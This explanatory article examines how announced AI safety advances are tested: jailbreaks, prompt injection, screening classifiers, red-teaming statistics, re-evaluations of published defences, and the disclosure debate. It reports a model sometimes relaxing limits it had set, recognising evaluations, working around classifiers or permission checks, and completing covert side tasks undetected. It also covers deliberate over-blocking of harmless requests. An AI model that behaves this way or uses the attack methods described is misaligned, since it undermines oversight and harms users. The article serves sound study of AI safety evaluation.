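# How experts and the public respond to announced AI safety advances, and the dispute over publishing attack methods

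## What do AI companies announce when they say a model is safer?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly announce that a new model is safer than its predecessors. "Safer" can mean that criminals will get less help from the model, or that the model itself lies less and takes fewer reckless actions, and announcements often include both claims. People then tend to argue about whether the improvement is real and large enough, and whether those who find ways around the protections should publish them.

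The claim matters commercially, since a company may cite its safety measures as the reason it can sell a powerful model at all. In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems and critical software. On June 9 it offered Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, explaining that its protections against misuse had become robust enough. Anthropic gave the same reasoning in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its November launch post for a later version.

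### Safeguards and how they fail

Safeguards are everything a company adds to prevent misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block the harmful ones. The written rules behind Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Access limits restrict who may use the riskiest abilities, and monitoring means checking for patterns of abuse afterwards. None of these works perfectly alone, so companies combine them and hope that an attacker who gets past one will meet another. Security experts call this defence in depth, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's protections for that model in those terms.

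A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should block. Suppose a newspaper's chatbot is told never to reveal crossword answers, but a reader gets one by wording the request oddly. The jailbreak is narrow if it unblocks only one specific behaviour, such as giving the answer to today's seven across, and universal if it works across a whole class of forbidden requests, such as requests for the answer to any clue in any puzzle.

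In a prompt injection, someone attacks a model's user by hiding instructions in material the model will read. The model then acts against the user's wishes. For example, a cook asks an assistant to summarise a recipe from a website. The site's owner has hidden a line in the page telling AI systems to praise a certain olive oil, and the summary praises it.

Adversarial examples are inputs altered, usually slightly, in a way that makes a machine-learning system misread them. In the textbook case, changing a few pixels in a photograph of a cat makes the program label it a toaster, although a person still sees a cat.

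Safeguards also fail in the opposite direction, by refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some of this over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests that it knows are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. This hinders people doing ordinary work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it still barred areas such as virology and toxicology. Those areas are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves protection and harm, and the wording of a question seldom shows which one the asker intends.

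How much a failure matters depends on uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools give. Anthropic's post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but one that produces the same answer today gives no uplift because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

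### Four claims that sound alike

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic claimed that the model refused harmful requests, that classifiers outside the model blocked dangerous work, that testers had found no universal jailbreak, and that the model itself behaved well. Each of these claims can be true even if the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Refusal is the easiest to measure. A company sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests and counts the replies that give no harmful help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, reports such a count across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5 through the direct access that software developers use, which has no standing instructions from Anthropic. It gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. The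 two models did about the same on Anthropic's own website, where standing instructions about safety precede every conversation, with 99.53% for Fable 5.1 and 99.54% for Fable 5.

Scores also depend on how answers are marked. Fable 5.1 also trailed another recent model, Claude Opus 5, and most of that gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where Anthropic's deliberately strict grading often penalised answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. To support a claim of better refusal, a company therefore has to test both models with the same questions, marking and set-up, and check that the model said to be safer has not simply become unhelpful. Anthropic ran a parallel set of innocent requests on sensitive subjects, and Fable 5.1 refused none of them without standing instructions and 0.34% of them on the website. Even a fair comparison of this kind covers only outright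 requests made in a single message. In longer simulated conversations, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

Some safety claims concern the classifiers around a model rather than the model itself. When the classifiers on Fable 5 detect a request about hacking, or about most of biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tests with the classifiers on, but noted that nobody in those tests had tried to evade the classifiers. The tests therefore measured whether the classifiers recognise a forbidden subject when it is undisguised (coverage), but not how well they hold up against someone trying to disguise it (robustness). The number of blocked requests means little by itself, since any company can block more harmful requests by blocking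 more of everything. Anthropic initially reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the switch to the older model. To show that a classifier has improved, a company would have to report the share of harmful requests it catches, the share of innocent ones it catches by mistake, and how both hold up under attack.

Companies get their evidence about how well a model resists attack from red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. The testers may be a company's own staff, contractors, or outsiders who earn a reward for each flaw they report (a bug bounty). Anthropic said of Fable 5 that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. In the same passage it disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported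 about 74 hours of testing by one contractor, Trajectory Labs, again with no universal jailbreak. The contractor reported 11 candidate breaks, and four of the sessions that produced them ended in a working exploit. In each of the four, a second, weaker model supplied the decisive part, and Anthropic judged that the material from Fable 5.1 was of a kind its policy permits.

A company that reports "no universal jailbreak" is saying that testers looked for one and didn't find it. The value of that result depends on who the testers were, how skilled they were, what reward they were offered, how long they spent, and what counted as a success. The model may still have many narrow jailbreaks. The most informative test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. One of Anthropic's partners tried harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques,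 and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests, which shows resistance to old methods. Anthropic's internal test comes closer to what a determined person would do, because it gives an automated attacker 400 turns and lets it go back and retry whenever the safeguards stop it.

Testers often summarize such results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, ran its automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 200 harmful or dual-use questions. The attacker extracted useful information for two of them, a rate of 1%.

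The claim that the model itself behaves better is about what researchers call alignment, roughly whether a model acts as its makers and users intend, and has little to do with these mechanisms. Alignment covers deception, recklessness and disobedience as well as willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic measures it largely with an automated audit that scores the model's conduct. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than the model underlying Fable 5, so whether it counts as "safer" depends on which model it is compared with.

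A harder problem with audits is that the model may notice them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged significant rates of awareness of being under evaluation, which the model did not always put into words. Good conduct in a test is then evidence only of how the model behaves in tests, and a company that wants to claim more has to show that the model acts the same way when it thinks the situation is real. Records of actual use help. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with the September model and found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. That is reassuring to the extent that monitoring can detect such behavior, but Anthropic also found this model unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection and took that as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

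### Where the claims appear

A company can describe the same finding differently in different documents. A research paper describes a method, the experiments behind it and usually its limits. A launch post announces a product. Anthropic's post for Fable 5 put the safety results alongside prices, benchmark scores and praise from early customers, and introduced the model as one "we've made safe for general use". In the system card, a long technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic wrote the same day that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic also conceded, lower in the launch post, that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible.

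System cards contain most of the checkable detail. They are long (the one for Fable 5 is more than 300 pages), and companies revise them after publication. Sixteen days after launch, Anthropic changed the summary's rating of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. System cards are not independent audits, even when outside testers contribute. Anthropic states in the September card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

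A company can also present its claim as a public challenge to break the system, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. In such a challenge, the company still writes the rules and decides what counts as a win, but it no longer picks all the attackers.

### Who answers

Government institutes can examine models most closely because companies give them early access. AISI has tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and the United States has a counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Academics publish new attacks and test whether published defences work against them. Security practitioners and software developers tend to ask whether old problems have been fixed. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of attacks that researchers published in 2023, and remarked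 that the company still insisted no "universal" jailbreak had been found.

Hobbyist jailbreakers work quickly and in public. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that one of them claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disagreements can have large consequences. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for nearly three weeks that June after the US government learned of a different jailbreak, which was also disputed.

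Journalists look at the company's conduct over time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the public release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Independent commentators read the system cards, which most people will not. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's judgement that its November model fell short of the company's higher danger threshold for biology, but rejected its judgement on the automation of AI research and complained that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". Ordinary users mostly encounter safeguards as refusals, and they report over-blocking.

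These groups often seem to contradict one another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing given after GPT-5 appeared in 2025, Davies observed that breaking models looks very easy on Twitter and perhaps very hard in company papers. Part of his explanation is that companies defend some subjects far more heavily than others. A model can resist questions about biological weapons for hours and still produce something offensive within minutes, so a company's system card and a screenshot mocking its model may both be accurate.

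### What the disputes are about

The argument over whether announced safety advances are real and sufficient is mostly about how long a safeguard delays attackers, which attackers it delays, and whether that is enough given the harm the model could do if misused. Few people on either side claim that safeguards are perfect or worthless. When Anthropic lost permission to offer Fable 5 freely, it wrote that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Its stated aim is to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Davies reported real progress but added that his team had still broken every model it had tried to test.

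The argument over publication starts from coordinated disclosure, a custom in computer security in which someone who finds a flaw tells the affected maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Anthropic endorses the usual case for responsible disclosure of software flaws, that defenders gain more from knowing what to repair than attackers gain from reading the same report. Yet its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks gives a technique that is already public the highest mark for how easily an attacker can obtain it, which raises its severity. Both positions make sense if a fix arrives quickly, as it often does with ordinary software. Jailbreaks, as Anthropic concedes, are generally harder to find and patch than software flaws, so a published method may keep working for some time.

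## What happened to earlier robustness claims when others tested them?

Specialists distrust announcements of new safeguards largely because older ones proved weaker than reported. Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly run adaptive attacks on published defences for machine-learning systems and found that most of the reported protection disappeared. The early cases involved adversarial examples used against image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. In 2025 some of the same researchers turned to defences for language models.

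### Image classifiers

Defensive distillation was one of the most promising early defences. A developer trains one network normally, then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities (80% likely to be a seven, 20% a one) instead of the plain label "seven". Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They also found that as they raised a setting called the temperature, the success rate of attacks on handwritten digits fell from 91% to 24% and finally to 0.5%, a trend that usually suggests the mechanism works.

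Defensive distillation, a method for protecting neural networks against altered inputs, did not hold up when others tested it. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner, two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that they had made a protected network give the wrong answer of their choice on 96.4% of images of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reported 100% success on digits and on small colour photographs, with or without distillation. Protected networks required somewhat larger alterations, but Carlini and Wagner considered this almost worthless as protection.

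Carlini and Wagner also worked out why the original test had made distillation look more effective than it was. Most attack programs measure how a network's answer responds to tiny changes in the picture. Distillation shrank that response so much that the computer rounded it to zero, and the programs stopped even though pictures that could fool the network still existed. A higher temperature shrank the response further, which would explain why attacks had failed more often as the temperature rose.

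Other researchers tried to detect altered images and reject them, since labelling them correctly had proved so hard. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea. Six did much worse than believed even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could evade all ten. Against this attacker, five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

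One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it. Once the attacker accounted for it, the attack succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. Another detector relied on a real statistical difference between natural and altered digits. Carlini and Wagner traced that difference to the edges of the pictures, which are almost always blank in the digit collection's natural images but not in altered ones. The difference disappeared in colour photographs. A third detector checks whether the network's answer stays the same when the network behaves slightly randomly, and they described it as not completely broken. It forced attackers to alter colour photographs about five times as much, though a person still couldn't see the change.

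*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences. These were all the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the system and did not rest on a mathematical proof. Their developers all argued that they held up against adaptive attacks, so they were less open than the earlier defences to the objection that the people who built them hadn't tried to attack their own work.

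Seven of the nine, however, relied on disrupting the signal that attack programs follow, much as distillation had. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partly. The developers of one defence, which recodes the brightness of each pixel, had reported that the classifier still labelled 80% of images correctly under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. They cut another defence's accuracy from 46% to 9%. A third team had reported 32.8% accuracy and dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind, and accuracy fell to zero.

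By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test by its own authors, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were adequate. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and weakened or defeated all of them. A defence in which many small classifiers correct one another's errors fell from a reported 57% accuracy under attack to less than 5%. A method that encourages several networks to disagree fell from 48% to zero. Another, which blends each picture with others before labelling it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, roughly what the same network achieved without the blending.

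These attacks needed no new techniques. Changing the settings of a standard attack and running it longer was enough to cut the accuracy of the networks trained to disagree from 48% to 10%. Many of the original teams had tested adaptively in a loose sense, by reusing an attack adapted to an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. They contacted all thirteen teams before publishing. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

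A more recent case shows that attackers' results need checking too. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (August 2024) proposed making classifiers robust by combining evidence from a picture at several scales. A rebuttal, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, followed in November. The rebuttal now cites a 2025 note on implementation errors in recent adaptive attacks against this type of defence. A bug in an attack program could, for instance, let it alter a picture by more than the test allows, which would make the defence look weaker than it is.

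### Claims that held up

Athalye and colleagues could not push two of the nine ICLR defences below their claimed accuracy under attack. Both used forms of adversarial training, in which developers generate altered images while they train the network and teach it to label them correctly. The better defence labelled 47% of attacked colour photographs correctly. The other labelled only about 15% correctly, against smaller alterations, but its authors had claimed no more than that because they had run a strong attack themselves before publishing.

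The protection was real but limited. Even the better defence failed on more than half of the pictures under attack, whereas an ordinary network correctly labels about 95% of unaltered photographs of this kind. Adversarial training was also hard to apply to large image collections, and it helped a network much less against kinds of alteration absent from its training.

Adversarial training also proved hard to improve on. The pixel-recoding method that fell to 30% included adversarial training, which would have done better alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same with several of the thirteen defences they tested. Adding a second protection to one that works can therefore make a system less robust, and the developer will not notice if the attack used for training and testing is too weak.

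Certified defences make a different kind of claim, backed by a mathematical proof that no alteration below a stated size can change the classifier's answer. A better attack cannot overturn such a proof, although a mistake in the proof or the software could. The guarantee covers only the stated size and type of alteration. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that such proofs were much harder to obtain in practice than attacks and had so far always required approximations. Athalye and colleagues left two certified defences out of their study, and none of the other re-evaluations described here attacked one, so the claims for certified defences stand but were not tested in these studies.

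Some attacks only partly succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues first thought that one defence, which uses adversarially trained detectors, had been developed correctly in every respect, and they expected it to resist their attacks. They cut its accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, and doubted that they could reduce it much further. They also cautioned that the ideas behind many of the thirteen defences might still have merit, though the original tests had not shown it.

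### Language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but attacks adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. The paper argued that the field had forgotten what it learned from image classifiers. Most developers were testing their defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence.

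Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. Known attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time in some set-ups, but the new attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO adds an optimised prompt to block jailbreaks, and 98% of attacks succeeded against it.

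Another three defenses train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. Their attacks also succeeded in every case they tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

Four more defences are screening classifiers: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The remaining two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel checks whether a detector model can still repeat a hidden key after reading suspicious text. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request and looks for actions that occur in both runs, since those probably came from the suspicious text rather than the user. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the group got past it every time.

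The table gives results for seven of the twelve against prompt injections placed in messages or calendar entries in a simulated workplace. The adaptive figures count scenarios in which an automated attacker found at least one successful injection within 800 tries, so they do not give the chance that a single try will work. The last column shows how often the assistant completed its ordinary tasks.

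| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
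| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who used only that test would have concluded the model was immune. GPT-5 Mini was still clearly harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues believed a larger budget would overcome its resistance, but they did not show this. PIGuard was the most resistant of the add-ons on Gemini, but with it the assistant failed nearly half of the ordinary tasks it had previously completed.

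The group also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Contestants could watch the assistant's actions but did not know which defence, if any, was present. Together they beat all 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios that the automated attacker also tried, it succeeded in 69%, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every one. That comparison favours the humans, because one success by anyone counted for all of them. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the automated attacker did better than the other two.

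Most individual submissions failed, however, and success rates varied widely. With MELON, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 11.1% without it. Spotlighting seemed to make attacks more successful on four of the six models in its challenge. Success rates against GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini stayed below 3% in every reported challenge, with or without a defence. The group warned that these percentages partly reflect who took part and how often they repeated their attacks. Even so, they suggest that the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of defence.

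Most of the researchers worked for companies that sell language models. Six of the fourteen were at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, and one, Carlini, at Anthropic. The others included academics and two people from HackAPrompt, which runs contests in attacking language models and so benefits from the finding that human testers outperform machines. These affiliations are a reason to check the results, but they don't clearly point to a bias in one direction, such as wanting outsiders' defences to look weak. The group also broke Model Armor, a Google product, and Prompt Sandwiching, for which it cited a description by one of its own members, Sander Schulhoff.

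### From the record to a new announcement

Excluding the contested 2024 case, these re-evaluations covered 45 defences, and the original robustness claims held up in full for only two. Another defence of the same kind would probably fail too. But the 45 are not a random sample of all defences, and a company's safeguards differ from most of them, so a newly announced safeguard may not fail at the same rate.

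Researchers' preference for easy targets explains less of the record than one might expect. They do have reason to choose defences that look weak, because a successful attack makes a publishable paper and a failed one usually doesn't. But Athalye and colleagues tested every defence at one conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that reviewers had accepted and that each illustrated a distinct idea, and they reported every result. If anything, peer review should have removed some of the weakest candidates.

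Selection is a bigger concern in the 2025 study. Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defences that covered a range of techniques, but left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. They explained that their attack was bound to fail against such designs in most of the scenarios, and that these designs suit only some tasks. Five of the fourteen researchers had helped to create CaMeL. Leaving it out was reasonable for a study of how people test defences, but the finding that all twelve failed does not apply to every approach to preventing prompt injection.

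The record also comes from a small group of researchers, and Carlini took part in all the re-evaluations that make up the 45. Results from a few unusually skilled attackers show what is possible, but they are weaker evidence of what an ordinary criminal would manage. Other researchers can at least check much of the work, because the teams behind the image studies released their code.

The tests may also not resemble the danger a company says it has protected against. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and only two against jailbreaks. Their results therefore bear more directly on a claim that an assistant can safely read strangers' email than on a claim that a model won't help someone make a weapon. They regard both kinds of attack as versions of a problem that researchers had studied in image classifiers for a decade. That is plausible for a classifier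 that screens text, which is also a neural network, but it is only an analogy when a safeguard also depends on access limits or human review.

Attackers in these studies often had more information than a company would give them. The 2018 and 2020 studies assumed full access to the classifier. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) called it an open question whether defences that fail under that assumption might still work against someone with less access. Secrecy alone is not very reassuring, because Carlini and Wagner evaded detectors in 2017 by practising on copies they had trained themselves. The automated attacker in 2025 needed no access to the models' inner workings, but it did receive the screening classifiers' confidence scores, which a company can withhold.

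The most important difference may be in what a company promises. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. A company that claims only to slow attackers down could accept all of their results. Their figures include some evidence about delay, most of it unfavourable to the defences. Successful automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro typically took 13 tries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the number from 58 to 110. A few dozen extra tries hardly hinder an automated attack that nobody is monitoring, but they could matter on a service that suspends suspicious accounts. The experiments did not include such suspensions.

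Companies also rely on several layers of defence, whereas most of these studies tested only one. However, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining weak defences for image classifiers gave little more protection than the individual parts, even when they seemed complementary. Nasr and colleagues likewise got past combinations of screening classifiers. In both studies, though, the layers were automated checks that an attacker could probe repeatedly and defeat together. When people monitor the system, or a rule closes an account after several blocked requests, each failed attempt can expose the attacker or bring a ban closer. Commercial safeguards since 2025 have combined more of these measures, so the older results don't establish how well they work.

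A company can also repair its safeguards after an attack, while a published defence stays the same until its authors revise it. That advantage depends on the company noticing the attack and finding a fix before much harm results. None of these studies measured how quickly companies do this.

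## Why can a low attack success rate mislead?

In February 2025 Anthropic reported that 4.4% of jailbreak attempts got past its Constitutional Classifiers in an automated test. An attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers run, how often they repeat them, and what they count as a success, so the 4.4% is not an attacker's chance of success. Any of these choices can lower the rate without making the model harder to misuse.

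### One try and many tries

Attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1−p)^k.

With p = 4.4%, that is about 36% after 10 tries and 89% after 50.

Real tries are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Attackers learn from what the model blocks, so their tenth try may be much better than their first. But someone who keeps making a request that the model reliably refuses may still fail after a thousand tries.

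Test results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the second effect. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) discusses Anthropic's chart of strong prompt injections, which succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within 10 tries and 63.0% within 100. If each try were independent, the rates would be about 38% within 10 tries and 99% within 100. The model therefore did better over many tries than the formula predicts, but 63% is still high.

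The gap arises because 4.7% is an average over cases of very different difficulty. Suppose 44 of a test's 1,000 harmful requests always get through and the rest never do. The success rate is 4.4% whether each request is tried once or fifty times. An attacker's chance of success is either 100% or 0%, depending on the request, rather than 4.4%.

According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially for any single request, but averages over many requests improve more slowly. The paper cites experiments in which the average success rate after k tries, ASR(k), roughly followed −log ASR(k) = a·k^(−b), where a and b depend on the model and the test. This held for mathematics problems and for an attack called Best-of-N Jailbreaking. A mixture of easy and hard requests can produce such a curve, because the easy ones succeed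 within a few tries while the hard ones keep failing.

A company can help readers by reporting how many scenarios an attacker broke as well as the average success rate. Anthropic reported both in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for an automated attacker that had 200 tries at each scenario. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of tries when the model was writing code and 0.54% when it was operating a computer's screen and keyboard, but it broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of the 14 computer-use scenarios. If every try had had the same chance of success, the attacker would have broken about two thirds of the scenarios in both tests.

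An attack success rate calculated over all attempts doesn't show how many test environments the attacker broke at least once. For its browser extension, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment and calculated the rate over all attempts. A rate of 1% could mean that the attacker broke every environment once, or that it broke one environment in a hundred on every attempt.

Researchers distinguish between average-case and worst-case security. In *Position*, a paper on why security research on language models is making so little progress, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conceded that newer models seemed harder to attack on average, but they saw barely any improvement in the worst case. Average-case security still matters for everyday abuse, because a company with millions of users, few of them determined attackers, prevents a good deal of harm by stopping casual attempts. It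 matters much less when a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

### What a clean record is worth

Anthropic also reported that outside testers had spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Statisticians use the rule of three for records like this. If n independent trials produce no event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n, because at that rate n trials would produce no event only about 5% of the time (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05).

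For 3,000 hours of testing, the upper bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the test record alone cannot rule out a rate that high, and 25 people working full time put in 1,000 hours in a week.

Even this assumes that all hours of testing are equally useful, but an expert's hour is worth more than a beginner's. One person working for a hundred hours also builds on earlier attempts, whereas a hundred people working for an hour each would probably spend most of that time on the same familiar tricks. In Anthropic's later public challenge, for instance, nobody cleared every level until the sixth day. The bound also applies only to attackers who resemble the testers, and a real attacker may have more patience or better tools.

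More recent tests in which every attack failed also need careful interpretation. In June 2026 Willison discussed a contest in which people sent about 6,000 attempts to an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and failed to extract its secret. By the rule of three, we can be about 95% confident that similar attempts succeed no more than about once in 2,000. Willison accepted that such attacks had become much harder, but wrote that the failures offered "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

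Two months later Anthropic published a stronger result for auto mode, a safeguard in its programming tool Claude Code. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had hired, recorded no successes in 720 attempted prompt injections. If the attempts are treated as independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1 in 240. But Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the test consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, 72 is the better count, and the bound rises to about 1 in 24.

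The security researcher Johann Rehberger then got past auto mode on Opus 5 within weeks. He reported success in three of five runs for his main attack, and in three of five and four of five for two variants. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so five runs are too few to estimate the rate well, though one success is enough to show that a break is possible. His result may not contradict the earlier zero, because the model never obeyed hidden instructions in his attack, and Willison agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection. A zero success rate for one kind of attack doesn't rule out success with another.

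Headlines often omit such limits. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers after no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The article did explain that this result applied only with auto mode on. The scenarios were not a random sample of what browsers encounter. Even if they had been, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 1 in 43 being breakable.

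A clean record is still useful evidence. The rule of three uses only the count, so someone who also knows that the testers were skilled, well paid and familiar with the defence can reasonably expect an attack success rate well below the bound.

### Known attacks and new ones

The twelve language-model defences that were broken in 2025 showed how far results on a fixed set of known attacks can differ from results against an adaptive attacker. Nasr and colleagues added that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break. In their view, an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, and can at most show that serious attempts to break it failed.

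Companies have partly accepted this. Anthropic cites the 2025 study in the Opus 5 card and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can be falsely reassuring. It had also retired one benchmark because its models scored at or near the maximum.

The replacement is still a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that people wrote during a competition. An attacker using them broke Opus 5 within 15 tries 2.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is informative but not quite fair, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some. Anthropic also warned against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, since contestants had developed some of the attacks on that model.

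Adaptive tests can also become outdated. For the coding scenarios, Gray Swan trained its attacker on earlier models and then used it on the new ones. The success rate fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. Part of that fall might be because the attacker was better suited to older models, but probably not all of it. In the computer-use test, Gray Swan optimised the attacker directly on the test scenarios, and the rate fell by about as much, from 7.14% to 0.54%.

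Fixed tests require few resources and are repeatable, and every model gets the same questions, whereas an adaptive result depends on the attacker's skill. A bad score on a fixed test is also conclusive, even if a good one isn't. Adaptive tests can exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had hundreds of tries, while real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and risk detection each time they fail.

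No one knows how close the best available test comes to the worst possible attack, and Rando and colleagues explain why this is harder to settle for language than for images. Researchers studying image classifiers could limit the attacker to small changes, typically at most 8 steps on a pixel's 255-step brightness scale, and let a program search for the most damaging one. Text has no comparable limit. Small changes in wording also give a search program little guidance, so people often find better attacks than programs do. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the testers didn't think of a stronger attack.

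Rando and colleagues propose separating demonstrations of real weaknesses, which are useful even when "harm" is vaguely defined, from research aimed at scientific progress, which needs narrow problems that researchers can state exactly and measure. They also consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a model need only never produce certain content. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it difficult even to define what the model must never produce.

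### Who decides what counts as a success?

An attack on an image classifier has clearly succeeded if the classifier labels a cat as a toaster, but to tell whether a jailbreak has succeeded, someone has to judge whether the answer is actually harmful. Tests produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have a program judge them, and the choice of program can greatly change the measured success rate.

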